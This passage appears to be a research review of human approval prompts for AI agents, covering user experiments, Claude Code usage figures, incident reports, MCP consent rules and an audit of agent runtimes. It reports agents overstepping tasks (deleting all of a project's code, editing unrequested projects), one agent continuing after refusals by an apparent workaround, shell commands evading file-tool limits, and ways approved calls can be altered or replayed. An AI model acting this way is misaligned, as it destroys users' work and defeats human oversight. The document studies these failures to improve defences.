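Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. Harmful approvals fell by 22.5 percentage points when people saw the full log instead of the short description, and by another 8.3 points when the prompt linked those facts. After statistical adjustment, linking reduced harmful approvals by an estimated 7.9 points, with a 95% interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. Linking may well help, but the study was too small to establish this. There is slightly better evidence that linking saved time, about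 five seconds per decision compared with the full log.

Participants took twice as long with the linked version as with the short description and rated the work as considerably more demanding. They also approved 103 of 120 legitimate requests instead of 110. Half of all requests in the study were harmful, so losing seven legitimate approvals seems worthwhile to avoid 37 harmful ones. If only 10 requests in 1,000 were harmful and people approved at the same rates, the linked version would stop about three more harmful actions than the short description, but people would also refuse about 58 more legitimate ones and spend nearly five more hours deciding. The rates would probably change if harm were rare, and the difference in legitimate approvals is itself uncertain. The calculation is still a reason to reserve the linked version for actions whose consequences justify the extra time.

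The linked version was weak when the harm depended on a chain of several earlier steps. Participants approved 7 of 30 such requests with it, the same number as with the log. Hossain and colleagues suggest that one sentence may be too short to explain such a long chain. Participants also saw only accurate statements. In a real product, a monitor would have to produce these statements, and nobody has yet tested whether people would notice a confident one that was wrong.

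### Fewer prompts and more approvals

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, found that in one design, removing unnecessary prompts made people less careful with the rest. If people approve harmful actions because they are tired of prompts, this should have made them more careful. The study followed 113 people without professional software backgrounds through a simulated day with an assistant that handled their inbox, got them to the airport and finished their travel plans.

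The assistant proposed 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the day's tasks, and seven were overreach, meaning they went beyond what the user had asked for. These included buying a $25 lounge pass, reading private messages and posting publicly that the user was travelling. Yan described each action to everyone in the same neutral words and changed only how they gave permission.

One group approved or refused every action. For another, an automated reviewer allowed eight actions and referred the other ten, including all the overreach, to the user. The remaining participants set four rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. Yan assigned the actions to these four categories by hand, so errors in the study's tool-labelling classifier couldn't affect the outcome.

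| | Approve every action | Reviewer refers some actions | User-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach approved when a prompt appeared | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Total time on decisions and rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

After statistical adjustment, the user-written rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approving every action did (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also did worse than the automated reviewer, but that difference wasn't reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. The rules didn't reliably save time, because people had to spend time writing them.

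The rules failed mostly because they postponed the decision. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. The rules group faced 245 overreach actions. "Never" rules blocked 31 of these and "allow" rules let 15 through. The other 199 led to prompts, and participants approved 133 of them. This happened even for private information, where "never" would have blocked both overreach actions with no downside for the user. Participants couldn't know that when they wrote the rule, so "ask" probably looked like the cautious choice.

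Selection partly explains the high approval rate in this group. Someone who wrote "never" for spending money didn't see the lounge-pass prompt, so the people who did see it may have been more willing to say yes. But selection can't explain the whole result, because the share of overreach blocked includes everything the "never" rules stopped, and this group's share was still the lowest of the three.

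Yan's result counts against the claim that fewer prompts make people more careful. Both designs with fewer prompts had higher approval rates for overreach than the design with 18, although the difference was small for the automated reviewer. Participants may have felt that writing the rules had already protected them, or that a request that still reached them under those rules must be reasonable. Seeing the necessary actions may also have helped people who saw all 18 prompts recognise actions they hadn't asked for. Yan's data can't distinguish between these explanations.

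The study also provides little evidence about severe fatigue, because its sessions had eighteen prompts in about 11 minutes, far fewer than the 50 or more at which Anthropic's testers did worst. Cutting a hundred prompts to twenty might still improve attention. But the results contradict the assumption that people will put the effort saved on some prompts into the ones that remain.

Approving overreach wasn't always a mistake. One of the seven actions was a call to the airport to confirm the user's flight, and 30 of the 34 people who were asked to approve every action allowed it. Excluding that call, the approval rates for overreach are 32%, 40% and 61%, so the gap remains. Some people may also have wanted the insurance or the lounge pass, particularly since the money wasn't theirs. But others went against their own stated wishes. Before the simulated day, participants had answered questions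 about similar cases. There were 56 cases where a participant had answered "never" and later received a prompt for a similar overreach action, and they approved it in 24 of them.

The recruitment weakens the comparison. Yan first assigned people to the three designs at random, then recruited more people for the rules group alone because it was smaller. Among the 94 first-round participants, the rules blocked 25.0 points less overreach than approving every action, so the result didn't depend on the later recruits. But only 16 of those 94 were in the rules group. All participants lived in the United States and came from one online testing service. The study also had no formal ethics review because Yan had no access to a review board.

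Participants reported a strong sense of control in all three designs, including the one that blocked the least overreach. A product team that relied on satisfaction surveys would probably not notice that this design blocked less than the others.

### Persuasive wording on its own

No published experiment appears to have changed only the persuasive wording of an agent's approval prompt and measured what people approved. Anthropic replaced the command itself, Hossain and colleagues changed which facts the prompt contained, and Li and colleagues changed the warnings around the agent's answers. Yan kept the descriptions neutral and lists experiments on wording as future work.

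Of the studies of people, Tang and colleagues' comes closest to testing manipulative approval prompts. Everyone in it who met a false deadline or a shaming message avoided it, whether they were working alone or supervising an agent, while most people working alone fell for hidden information and preselected settings. The resistance to visible pressure may not carry over to requests from a person's own assistant, because the pressure in the study was on a website, where many people expect sales tactics. Only about eleven people met each pattern in each condition.

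*Advertising to Agents* (2026) uses the right kind of design, but it tests language models rather than people. In each trial, an agent receives a request and the listings of two tools, and must call exactly one. The listings are built from the same parts and differ only in the one under test, such as a claim that the tool is popular, an endorsement by experts or a promise of delighted users, so any difference in how often the agent picks each tool must come from the wording. In some trials, the praised tool is the worse choice because it lacks a necessary function or asks for data that the task doesn't require.

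A version of the experiment with human participants would keep the tool call, the facts and the buttons the same, and add an invented deadline or an appeal to authority for half the participants. It would need both harmless and harmful requests, because urgency might make people approve everything more often. It should also place some prompts late in a long session, when tired participants may read little more than the urgent phrase. Until someone runs such a study, the case against manipulative wording in agent prompts rests on evidence from shopping sites and cookie notices, and no one knows how much a false deadline raises approval rates.

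### Why the catch rates differ so widely

The catch rate is the share of harmful requests that a reviewer refuses. Only Anthropic, Hossain and colleagues, and Yan measured something close to it. The table shows their results beside those of the two studies that measured noticing or avoidance.

| Study | How often harm occurred | Result | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One prompt per session | 13.6% refused | Not reported |
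| Li and colleagues | Every task | 8.6% to 25.0% noticed, depending on the warning | No harmless tasks |
| Hossain and colleagues | 6 of 12 requests | 45.0% to 75.8% refused, depending on the prompt | 8.3% to 14.2% |
| Yan | 7 of 18 actions | 39.6% to 59.6% blocked, depending on the design | 5.9% when people approved every action |
| Tang and colleagues | Every task | 25% to 100% avoided when supervising, depending on the pattern | No harmless tasks |

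Whether people could see the danger doesn't explain the pattern. Anthropic's testers saw a clearly dangerous command and refused it 13.6% of the time. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, the volunteers who saw only a short description refused 45.0% of the time, even though they had much less to go on because most of the harm lay in earlier steps.

The frequency of harmful requests is a better explanation. Someone who sees a suspicious request every second or third time soon learns to look for the next one, whereas Anthropic's testers saw only harmless prompts before the dangerous one. Hossain and colleagues expect habituation to become the main risk when harmful requests are rare, and they recommend experiments that vary the frequency. None of the five experiments did so, so the high catch rates may depend on a rate of harmful requests that users would rarely encounter outside an attack.

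Participants also had different tasks across the studies. Hossain and colleagues asked theirs to review requests, and Yan asked people to make decisions as though supervising a new assistant, so judging the agent was the task in both studies. Anthropic's testers were there to do coding work and had to answer each prompt before they could continue. Li and colleagues deliberately encouraged people to concentrate on the task, and one participant said they had missed the warnings because they were "more focused on solving problems". Most people who use an agent are also trying to finish their work and have no particular wish to supervise.

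In the study by Hossain and colleagues, the median decision took between 16 and 39 seconds. Yan's participants averaged about eight seconds a prompt when they approved every action. A developer who gave each of 50 prompts the 33 seconds that people spent on the linked version would spend almost half an hour on approvals.

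## What usage data and user reports show

Unlike the experiments, records from deployed products come from people doing their own work, often with a deadline. But because researchers didn't plant the harmful requests, they can't easily tell which approvals were mistakes.

### Approval rates in Claude Code

Most of the published figures come from Anthropic and cover its coding agent, Claude Code. They date from before mid-August 2026, when Anthropic began making the automated reviewer the default. Until then, Claude Code by default asked the user before running a command or changing a file. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accept 93% of these prompts. In August, Anthropic put the figure at 97%.

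Refusals fell from 7% to 3%, but Anthropic did not publish how many prompts or what period each figure covers. Users may have become less careful, or newer models may have proposed fewer bad commands. The mix of users may also have changed, since people who disliked the prompts could switch to the automated reviewer once it was available.

Anthropic accepts that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, but it takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many users click by reflex. It points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, but only 3% of single requests.

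This shows that users don't approve everything, but it is weaker evidence that they read plans carefully and commands carelessly, because users may reject a plan in order to revise it. Wang and colleagues found that some products let users edit an action or attach comments at the approval step. Products that record only approvals and rejections must count a response like "yes, but change the second step" as one or the other.

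A plan also contains more to object to. If people objected to 3% of individual actions, and each objection were independent of the others, they would reject 39% of 16-action plans (1 − 0.97¹⁶ ≈ 0.39). The same level of care could therefore produce both figures. This may not be the explanation, because real objections aren't independent and Anthropic doesn't report how long the plans were.

### What an approval rate cannot show

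Suppose one request in 1,000 is dangerous. A perfect reviewer would refuse only that one and approve 99.9% of requests. Users who approve 97% refuse more requests than the perfect reviewer, so their approval rate is not proof of inattention.

| Reviewer's behavior over 1,000 requests | Dangerous request | Harmless requests refused | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | Approved | 0 | 100% |
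| Makes no mistakes | Refused | 0 | 99.9% |
| Catches the danger, refuses some harmless requests | Refused | 29 | 97% |
| Misses the danger, refuses some harmless requests | Approved | 30 | 97% |

The last two reviewers have the same approval rate, but one catches every dangerous request and the other catches none. Nearly all the requests they refuse are harmless. People might refuse a harmless request because the agent chose the wrong file or because they changed their minds.

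The share of requests refused is *dc* + (1 − *d*)*r*, where *d* is the share of requests that are dangerous, *c* is the catch rate (the share of dangerous requests refused) and *r* is the share of harmless requests refused. An approval rate gives one equation with three unknowns, and when *d* is very small, the catch rate hardly affects the approval rate. With a 97% approval rate, we could be certain that some dangerous requests were approved only if more than 3% of requests were dangerous.

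Anthropic hasn't published that share for Claude Code. The nearest figure is in Anthropic's *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers tool calls made through Anthropic's public API. Claude, Anthropic's model, estimated that only 0.8% of those actions appeared irreversible. This is an imperfect measure of danger, because an irreversible action may be proper, such as sending an email the user wanted to send, and a reversible one may still do damage. The figure also comes from different products, so it is only weak evidence that dangerous requests are rare.

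Yan's experiment shows that an approval rate is a poor measure of how well people catch overreach. The participants who had to approve every action blocked about 60% of the overreach and refused about 6% of the necessary actions, so they approved about 73% of all actions. If only one action in 1,000 had been overreach and they had behaved the same way, they would have approved about 94%, which lies between Anthropic's two figures. Anthropic's paid testers, who missed 86% of the dangerous commands, could have had a similar overall rate.

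### Prompts that users have switched off

An approval rate covers only the prompts that appear, and many users have arranged to see fewer of them. Anthropic reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let Claude Code run at least some shell commands without asking. About 5% of users allowed any command. Another 43% allowed programs such as Python or Node, which run scripts. This second kind of rule is nearly as broad in practice, because the agent can put nearly any action in a script. The share of users with a hand-made rule was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

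By a broader measure, 62% of users had bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. This may include people who did so once, for something harmless. Anthropic also reports that 25% of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed. That figure counts sessions, so heavy users affect it more.

None of these figures show where the agent was running. Bypassing the checks can be reasonable in an isolated environment with no passwords or private files, but it is much riskier on a computer that can reach a company's live database.

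The rules also affect how to interpret the 97%. They keep many routine commands from triggering prompts, so the remaining requests may warrant refusal more often than the average command. But the people who still see prompts may differ from those who turned them off.

Experienced users rely less on approval prompts. In its study of autonomy, Anthropic found that about 20% of new users' sessions ran with full automatic approval, rising to more than 40% as users gained experience. Users also interrupted the agent more often, with the share of turns (single stretches of work by the agent) that they interrupted rising from 5% to about 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to stepping in when something goes wrong.

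That is plausible, but people who keep using an agent may differ from those who give up early. An interruption also comes after the agent has started work, so it can stop a long, misguided rewrite but can't undo a sent email or a leaked password.

Independent data also show that people who approve nearly everything may still correct the agent often. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 coding sessions from developers who had agreed to publish their logs. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted 4.5% of turns and pushed back after about 46% by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting a failure.

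Frequent pushback is poor evidence that users are checking for security risks. A language model labelled the pushback, and its labels don't separate security objections from complaints about the code. Users pushed back about as often when the agent wrote nearly all the code as when they shared the work, yet a security scanner found about three times as many new flaws per line in the agent-written code. The logs also come from early adopters who publish them, and these people may not be typical users.

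### The comparison of flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared the harm done in sessions with manual approval and in sessions with its automated reviewer. It used only sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged and whose accounts had opted in to data use. A model graded each session on two scales from 0 to 10.

One scale measured the severity of harm. A 0 meant a fully reversible change in the user's own workspace, a 7 meant damage to a production system, such as deleting rows from a live database, and a 10 meant irreversible harm to a whole company. The other scale measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm of 7 or more that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the automatically reviewed ones. The rate was higher in the manually approved sessions at every level of severity Anthropic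 tested.

These results describe actual harm, which makes them more useful than an approval rate, but both percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not all sessions. If there were equal numbers of manual and automatic sessions, with serious harm in 63 of each, the two methods would be equally safe. But if the safety systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 automatic ones, including all the harmful sessions, the results would be 6.3% and 2.4%. Anthropic doesn't say how many sessions it flagged in each group or what led to a flag. Uneven flagging could equally have hidden part of a real difference.

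The grading adds uncertainty because the model had to judge whether the user had asked for an action. It might mistake a click on "allow" for a request, and such clicks are much more common in manual sessions. Errors that depended on how the session was approved would be a bigger problem than errors that affected both groups equally. Anthropic reports no comparison with human graders.

The two groups of users probably also differed. In May and June, users had to opt in to the automated reviewer, and in March Anthropic had warned that it was no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. Users who followed that advice would have kept manual approval for work where severe harm was possible, which would raise the manual figure no matter how well they reviewed the prompts. But the automated reviewer lets an agent work longer without stopping, which gives the agent more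 chances to do harm in each session. That would raise the automated figure, which was still the lower of the two.

Some of the harmful commands in manual sessions may never have produced a prompt, because manual mode keeps users' broadest "allow" rules and the automated mode sets them aside. Anthropic doesn't say whether it excluded sessions with such rules. If it didn't, the 6.3% describes manual mode as people set it up, which is useful for choosing a default but doesn't show how well people judge the prompts they see. The comparison is modest evidence for the automated reviewer, but it can't show how much of the difference the reviewer caused.

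### Public reports of agents damaging files

Reports from individual users give details that usage statistics leave out. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, dated February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 205 were GitHub issues, and the rest came from social media, product forums, blogs and a public database of security flaws. In total, 158 reports described confirmed harm, 49 described demonstrated attacks, and 83 described weaknesses without a demonstrated effect.

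The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand to define their categories. An agent then labelled all 290, and the researchers reviewed its output. They found that user review was a factor in 105 reports. In 80 of these, the agent's actions were approved automatically, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. At least six reports fall into both categories.

The 80 cases are mostly different from the failure in Anthropic's experiment, where a person saw a dangerous command and allowed it. Users who turn on automatic approval never see the prompt. Zhong and colleagues attribute that choice to the burden of answering hundreds of prompts per session. In a related case, a user of the coding agent Cursor turned off its deletion protection so that it could clear up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

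The uninformative prompts showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. In one example, a user asked OpenAI's Codex to replace a word in a file. The prompt displayed a chain of commands that checked for the file, edited it and searched it afterward. It also offered to stop asking about the editing command. Accepting that offer would have allowed similar edits to other files. Short commands can be just as hard to judge, because a prompt may show only the name of a setup script when the user is approving everything inside it.

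The reports can't show how often such failures happen, because nobody knows how many sessions went well. Claude Code accounts for 97 reports and Codex for 61, but Claude Code may have had more users or a busier place to report problems. People also rarely file a report when they spot a dangerous request and refuse it, so the collection is missing most of the successes needed to calculate a catch rate.

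The reports also leave out harm that nobody noticed. Users noticed the damage immediately in 83% of the cases where Zhong and colleagues could tell when it was noticed, but the true share is probably lower. Of the reports that made clear whether recovery was possible, 40% described permanent harm.

### How practitioners explain their approvals

The October 2026 study *Let the Agent Do It?* asked people why they approve requests. Researchers interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and used the findings to write a survey. Of the 115 eligible respondents, 107 answered the questions about permissions, where they could select more than one answer.

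| What respondents said about permission requests | Share of 107 |
|---|---|
| They read requests carefully | 47.7% |
| They skim requests | 33.6% |
| They approve by default | 20.6% |
| They have become less careful over time | 33.6% |
| They check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully | 76.6% |
| They check unexpected requests more carefully | 63.6% |

The interviewees gave several reasons for approving request after request. One had worried about permissions at first but said "I stopped caring" after seeing many similar requests, and added that there were too many to go through. Another felt that clicking every ten seconds defeated the purpose of a tool meant to save time. A third often approved requests without much thought when rushing to finish something. Some paid less attention because the agent was working in a controlled environment, which may be a sound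 reason if the environment does contain the damage.

The researchers warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or a deadline rather than a preference. Software that uses past decisions to predict what a user would allow could therefore treat a tired person's clicks as standing permission.

The survey measures what people believe or are willing to say about themselves. According to the survey paper, the share who admit to becoming less careful is probably too low. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, people who felt confident about spotting problems noticed attacks no more often than others. The survey researchers also recruited through their own contacts and social media, which may have attracted people with strong views on permissions.

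Some interviewees described agents that did more than the task required while staying within their permissions. One person had given an agent access to a whole workspace but asked it to change only one project, and it changed others too. Another gave an agent full permission, and it created extra files and edited the project's introductory document. The researchers had dropped a survey question about unexpected behavior because its fixed answers were too restrictive, so the study doesn't show how common such behavior is.

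Zhong and colleagues found a similar problem in 50 of their 290 reports, where the agent understood the task but did more than it was asked to do. One user asked an agent to delete only the files it had created, and it deleted all the project's code. A permission usually covers a folder, a tool or a type of command, but the user has a particular task in mind. A user can sensibly allow an agent to edit a workspace without wanting most of the edits it could then make.

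Refusals can be just as unclear, because a recorded refusal doesn't prove that the harm was prevented. One interviewee in *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests, after which the agent stopped asking but continued to work. The interviewee believed that it had found a way around the refusals and couldn't tell whether the new approach respected them. The agent may have found an acceptable alternative. But in 77 of the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, shell commands could bypass the limits on an agent's built-in file tools.

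### What only a seeded test can establish

The practitioners' accounts fit the experiments in which participants paid less attention as prompts repeated. The reports of uninformative prompts also fit Hossain and colleagues' finding that participants approved fewer harmful requests when they saw more of the relevant facts.

Whether people take more care with risky actions is less certain, though most of the surveyed practitioners say they do. Participants who supervised a web-browsing agent did check its purchases, but participants in the study by Li and colleagues rarely noticed the attack in the task they considered most dangerous. More surveys won't resolve this, because people can't report dangers they didn't notice.

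Usage data also show behavior that a short experiment can miss. Yan's participants mostly chose "ask" when they wrote their rules, while about half of Claude Code's active command-line users have written a rule that lets commands run without a prompt. The two groups differ in many ways, but Yan's participants set their rules before seeing any prompts, and people may choose differently after months of prompts.

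To measure a catch rate, researchers need to know which requests were harmful. If they labeled real requests and one in 1,000 was harmful, they would have to examine about 100,000 to find 100 harmful ones. They would also need to know what each user had wanted. A seeded test, in which researchers plant the harmful requests, avoids most of that work.

Researchers also need a seeded test to find out whether a change to a prompt improves people's judgment. If a new design cut approvals from 97% to 90%, they would have to plant both harmful and harmless requests to learn which kind users were refusing more often.

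However, frequent planted requests can make people unusually alert. A company could reduce this effect by planting them very rarely in the ordinary work of users who had agreed to take part, and by changing only the text on the screen, as Anthropic did with its paid testers. None of the experiments or usage studies described so far tested people this way, so it is still unknown how often people catch such requests in their own work.

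## What code audits and specifications show about the text people approve

Many prompts in the user reports showed a command without explaining what it would do. Published standards and source code show why this can happen.

### What MCP asks of hosts

Under the consent principles in the November 2025 version of MCP, users must "explicitly consent to and understand all data access and operations" (Model Context Protocol, 2025), which would include running a tool. Hosts must also get consent before they expose a user's data to a supplier's server. But the principles say only that developers "should" provide clear screens for reviewing and authorizing actions. The announcement of the July 2026 version mentions no change to these principles.

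Technical standards often use a capitalized MUST for binding rules and SHOULD for recommendations. The consent principles use lower-case words, so they read more like statements of purpose than rules a host could break. The principle that users should understand what they approve would be hard to enforce however it was worded, because an auditor can check whether a host asked before it ran a tool, but not whether the user understood the question.

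Hosts must treat a supplier's annotations, such as a label marking a tool as read-only, as untrusted by default. Model Context Protocol (2026) explained in a March post that annotations are only hints and each host decides how much weight to give them. One host could therefore skip the prompt for a tool labeled read-only by a supplier it trusts, while another ignores the label, and both would comply with the standard.

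The supplier chooses a tool's title, and a person may read it before anything else in the prompt. The post describes the title as just a display name with no trust implications, but that may be true only for the software, which doesn't need the title to make decisions.

The rules are firmer for elicitation, the feature that lets a supplier ask the user questions during a tool call. The supplier can use a form displayed by the host or a link to a web page. Most of the rules below come from the Model Context Protocol's draft specification, and Kodathala and colleagues report the recommendation on frequency.

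| Matter | Rule | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Who is asking | The host shows which server sent the request | Binding |
| Refusal | The host offers clear ways to decline or cancel | Binding |
| Answers in a form | The user can review and change them before sending | Binding |
| Links | The host shows the domain and gets consent before opening the page | Binding |
| Passwords and other sensitive information | The supplier must not ask for them in a form | Binding on the supplier |
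| Frequency | The host limits the rate of requests | Recommendation |
| Design of the request | None | Left to the host |

The Agent Client Protocol, a separate standard whose elicitation rules are based on MCP's July 2026 text, gives the receiving software the same four duties. It recommends but does not require showing the user the message that came with the request.

None of the rules in the table requires the supplier's question to be accurate. The ban on sensitive information in forms covers passwords, access keys and payment credentials, according to the hosting company Vercel. A yes-or-no question about a payment collects none of these, so a supplier could read the rule as allowing that question in a form.

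Vercel adds that, in practice, the choice between a form and a link depends on what the host supports. Model Context Protocol (2026) forbids suppliers to send a type of request the host can't handle, and it treats a host that doesn't specify a type as supporting only forms. A supplier isn't allowed to use elicitation to ask such a host's user for a password.

Some suppliers plan to use elicitation for approvals. In the July announcement, the database company Supabase says it wants its tools to ask users to confirm the cost of a new project, or a query that would delete data, before proceeding. An honest question can help, because the supplier knows the price and the host may not. Users may also get two prompts for one action, one from the host and one from the supplier.

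The July version also includes an official extension, MCP Apps, that lets suppliers provide whole interactive screens. The host displays each screen in an isolated frame, which limits what the screen can reach. According to Model Context Protocol (2026), tools declare their screens in advance so that hosts can review them for security. The supplier still writes the words and designs the buttons.

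### What products ask and what they show

MCP leaves prompt design to hosts, and their choices vary widely. Wang and colleagues surveyed 21 agent products by reading documentation, engineering blogs and public incident reports. They counted 15 with approval at run time, including two that are missing from their detailed table. A product counted if it offered approval at all, so the count doesn't show how many prompts users see or how many users have turned them off.

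| | Usual design | Other designs |
|---|---|---|
| What the user approves | A single command or tool call | A plan, a set of file changes, or access to something new |
| What triggers a prompt | No single usual design | Every action, an action outside a sandbox, a high estimated risk, a command on a danger list, or the agent's own uncertainty |
| How the user can answer | Allow, refuse, or always allow | Edit the action or comment on it |
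| What the user sees | The raw command or call | A bare "Allow this action?", an explanation of the risk, a view of the changes to a file, or a summary with details on demand |
| What reduces fatigue | "Always allow" | A sandbox, approval of a whole plan, permission for a session, or no prompts |

The less common kinds of prompt give users the most information. A request to change a file may show the old and new text side by side, and a plan may describe the whole task. The far more common request to run a command usually shows only the command on one line, which a non-technical user often can't judge. By default, ChatGPT Actions and the agent Manus showed even less, with almost no context for the decision. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers approved harmful requests most often when they saw only a short description, so these prompts may leave out the facts that would help users most.

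A correctly configured sandbox, an isolated environment where the agent can act freely, reduces prompts without granting the wider permissions that "always allow" brings. Wang and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that sandboxing cut Claude Code's prompts by 84%.

Permissions were also much easier to widen than to narrow. Only two products, OpenClaw and the administrator version of Cursor, had any way to narrow access, and almost none showed users everything they had approved so far. Someone who clicks "always allow" ten times in a long session may have no screen that lists all ten permissions.

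The survey favors asking people only about risky actions. It cites RTBAS, a research system that stopped every targeted attack in its tests while completing only 2% less useful work. The survey says that no product had adopted this approach, but it also reports that Cursor prompts above a risk threshold and that Codex comes close by asking only when an action leaves its sandbox. This description is also out of date, because the survey stops in April 2026 and Claude Code made its automated reviewer the default in August.

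### What happened when researchers used the products

Michael and Roesner found differences between products that documentation alone might not reveal. They set up new accounts for five commercial agents and, where the product allowed it, gave the agent access to a test mailbox or a folder. They then assigned tasks under each permission setting, revoked the permissions and checked whether the agent could still act.

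ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode asked the user before every action that needed a permission, and the researchers found no way to approve actions in advance. ChatGPT's agent mode, which controls a remote browser, had no permission settings and opened Gmail without asking. A user could therefore be prompted for every email action in chat mode but never in agent mode.

Codex let users switch an automated reviewer on or off, but only for all tools in a session at once. The Claude chatbot had no such switch. When it approved the email draft mentioned earlier, its log marked the call as not requiring approval. The researchers reproduced this at least three times in June and July 2026 and reported it to Anthropic.

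Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, provides a rare example of inaccurate text from the host itself. When it asked to delete files in a folder, its warning implied that starting a new task would end the permission. The old task kept the permission and could use it again if the user reopened that task, so even a user who read the whole prompt would have misunderstood how long the permission lasted. The researchers found no way to revoke the permission within the app.

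Security researchers have also shown that prompts in released coding agents misdescribed the action the user was about to approve.

Most academic proposals try to avoid asking users for approval. Of the 21 research systems that Michael and Roesner reviewed, only three have the user judge actions as they arise, whereas four of the five commercial agents do so at least sometimes. Six of the research systems let users write permissions in ordinary language, and another six use the task or the user's earlier decisions to predict what the user would allow.

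That removes many prompts, but the user then approves a general rule, or never sees one, and the software must work out what the rule means for a particular call. Only six of the 21 systems clearly let users change or revoke a permission later. The commercial agents did better here, despite the failure in Claude Cowork.

### How the runtime audit worked

People using a product can see what appears on the screen, but not whether the action that runs is the one they approved. Kodathala and colleagues tested this in an October 2026 audit of ten agent runtimes, the software that runs an agent's steps and pauses it for approval. Developers build products on runtimes, so a weakness in one runtime can carry over to many products.

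The researchers wrote a test program for each of nine runtimes and ran it in isolation. A scripted stand-in replaced the language model, so the results don't depend on how a particular model behaves. For the tenth runtime, OpenClaw, they only read the released code, because OpenClaw needs a real model to run. CrewAI and AutoGen each offer two approval mechanisms, so the audit has 12 entries. One runtime, smolagents, has no built-in approval.

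The main test was for effect binding, which ties an approval to one exact action. If a user approves read access for Dana and the runtime saves only that approval was given, another program might change "read" to "edit" before the call runs. The researchers tried to make such changes through the runtime's documented function for resuming a paused agent, and by altering its saved data. A runtime passed if it withstood both methods, and partly passed if it withstood only the first.

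| What the researchers tested | Cases measured | Pass | Partial | Fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The approved action is the one that runs | 8 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| One approval allows one execution | 7 | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| The runtime limits repeated requests within a run | 7 | 0 | 0 | 7 |

OpenAI's Agents SDK, AutoGen's approval function and MCP's Python software passed the binding test. Google's ADK rejected five mismatched approvals but failed when its saved data was changed. LangGraph, Agno and Pydantic AI ran altered arguments after approval. CrewAI also did, because one piece of the developer's own code could change a call that another piece had approved. The researchers rated this problem as less severe.

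In the five partial results for single use, the runtime normally accepted an approval only once, but if someone restored an earlier saved state, the same approval could permit the action again. For example, a payment the user approved once could be made twice.

No runtime limited repeated requests in any of the seven cases measured, though a developer could add a limit in the finished product. In five of those cases, a single agent step could create 20 pending approvals, more than Yan's participants saw in their whole simulated day.

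### What rests on judgment

In the audit, the researchers judged how runtimes display requests by reading code or documentation, because there was no standard display to test against. These verdicts are among the 32 of 72 table cells based on reading rather than testing, and the researchers left all 32 out of their counts.

From that reading, Kodathala and colleagues conclude that every runtime that handles calls with named arguments leaves the display to the application's developer. The runtime supplies the recipient and the amount, and the developer decides whether the user sees them or only the agent's description. This conclusion seems fairly safe, since anyone who reads the code can see that a component is missing. It would be much harder to judge from the code whether a particular display is clear enough.

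OpenClaw was the only one with a ready-made card that exposes invisible characters and limits the length of the text, so a long or disguised command can't hide its important part. The researchers saw this card in the code but did not run it.

In an audit like this, one test that changes an approved call is enough to prove that the runtime doesn't always prevent such changes. But the attacker in these tests could already resume a paused agent or write to its stored data, and a careful developer may have blocked that access. So the results don't show how many finished products are exposed.

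They also don't show how often people are misled. Users could approve harmful requests as often as Anthropic's testers did, even with a runtime that passes every test. A runtime could also fail the binding test in a product whose users never encounter an attacker.

The audit also excludes Claude Code, Codex CLI and Cursor, whose code is proprietary. The researchers wrote manual tests for these products but did not run them, so the audit omits the agent behind most of the published usage data. The paper also proposes the researchers' own defense, which gives them a reason to emphasize gaps elsewhere, but they have published their tests and logs for others to check.

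Such results also become outdated quickly. An earlier security paper had listed Agno versions up to 3.0.9 as vulnerable to changes made after approval. Kodathala and colleagues repeated their test on that version and two later ones, and the change still worked on all three. The newest version had fixed a related fault that let an approved call run twice.

### When the supplier writes the question

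Kodathala and colleagues also tested MCP elicitation with forms and placeholder data, connecting a test supplier to a test client through the standard Python software. Even long runs of invisible characters reached the client unchanged, as did text that imitated trusted labels while the tool paid a different account from the one named.

In another test, the supplier prepared two payments to different accounts, one of 10 and one of 10,000. Both produced the same request to the user, so even a person with unlimited time could not have told them apart from the text in the form. Both went through after the client accepted.

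MCP nevertheless passed the binding test, because the supplier's server keeps the arguments and nothing in the test could change them after approval. But binding doesn't ensure that the approval question describes the call. AP2, a payment system from Google, had a milder form of the same gap. It ties each payment to the merchant's identifier, but its sample card displays a name the merchant chose, so two merchants can look alike.

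The researchers present the MCP results as observations about the design, not as a flaw in any deployed service. They note that the specification already directs sensitive interactions to web pages, and that a host could clean up or label the supplier's text before showing it. A question could still be dishonest with both measures in place. The supplier writes the question, receives the answer and carries out the action, so the user's answer protects them only if the supplier's code respects it.

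## Host controls that separate the action from the agent's description

The host holds the tool call, so it can write the approval prompt itself from the recipient, amount or file in the call, without relying on anyone else's account of the action. Kodathala and colleagues built a reference design that does this, Agent Step-Up (ASU), and tested it in the same October 2026 paper as their audit of runtimes. *The Verifiable Action Card* (Irshad, Mughees and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar control for agents that use web pages.

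Neither team tested its design on people. Scripts that imitate an approver produced most of the results below, and language models produced a few.

### From tool call to stored action

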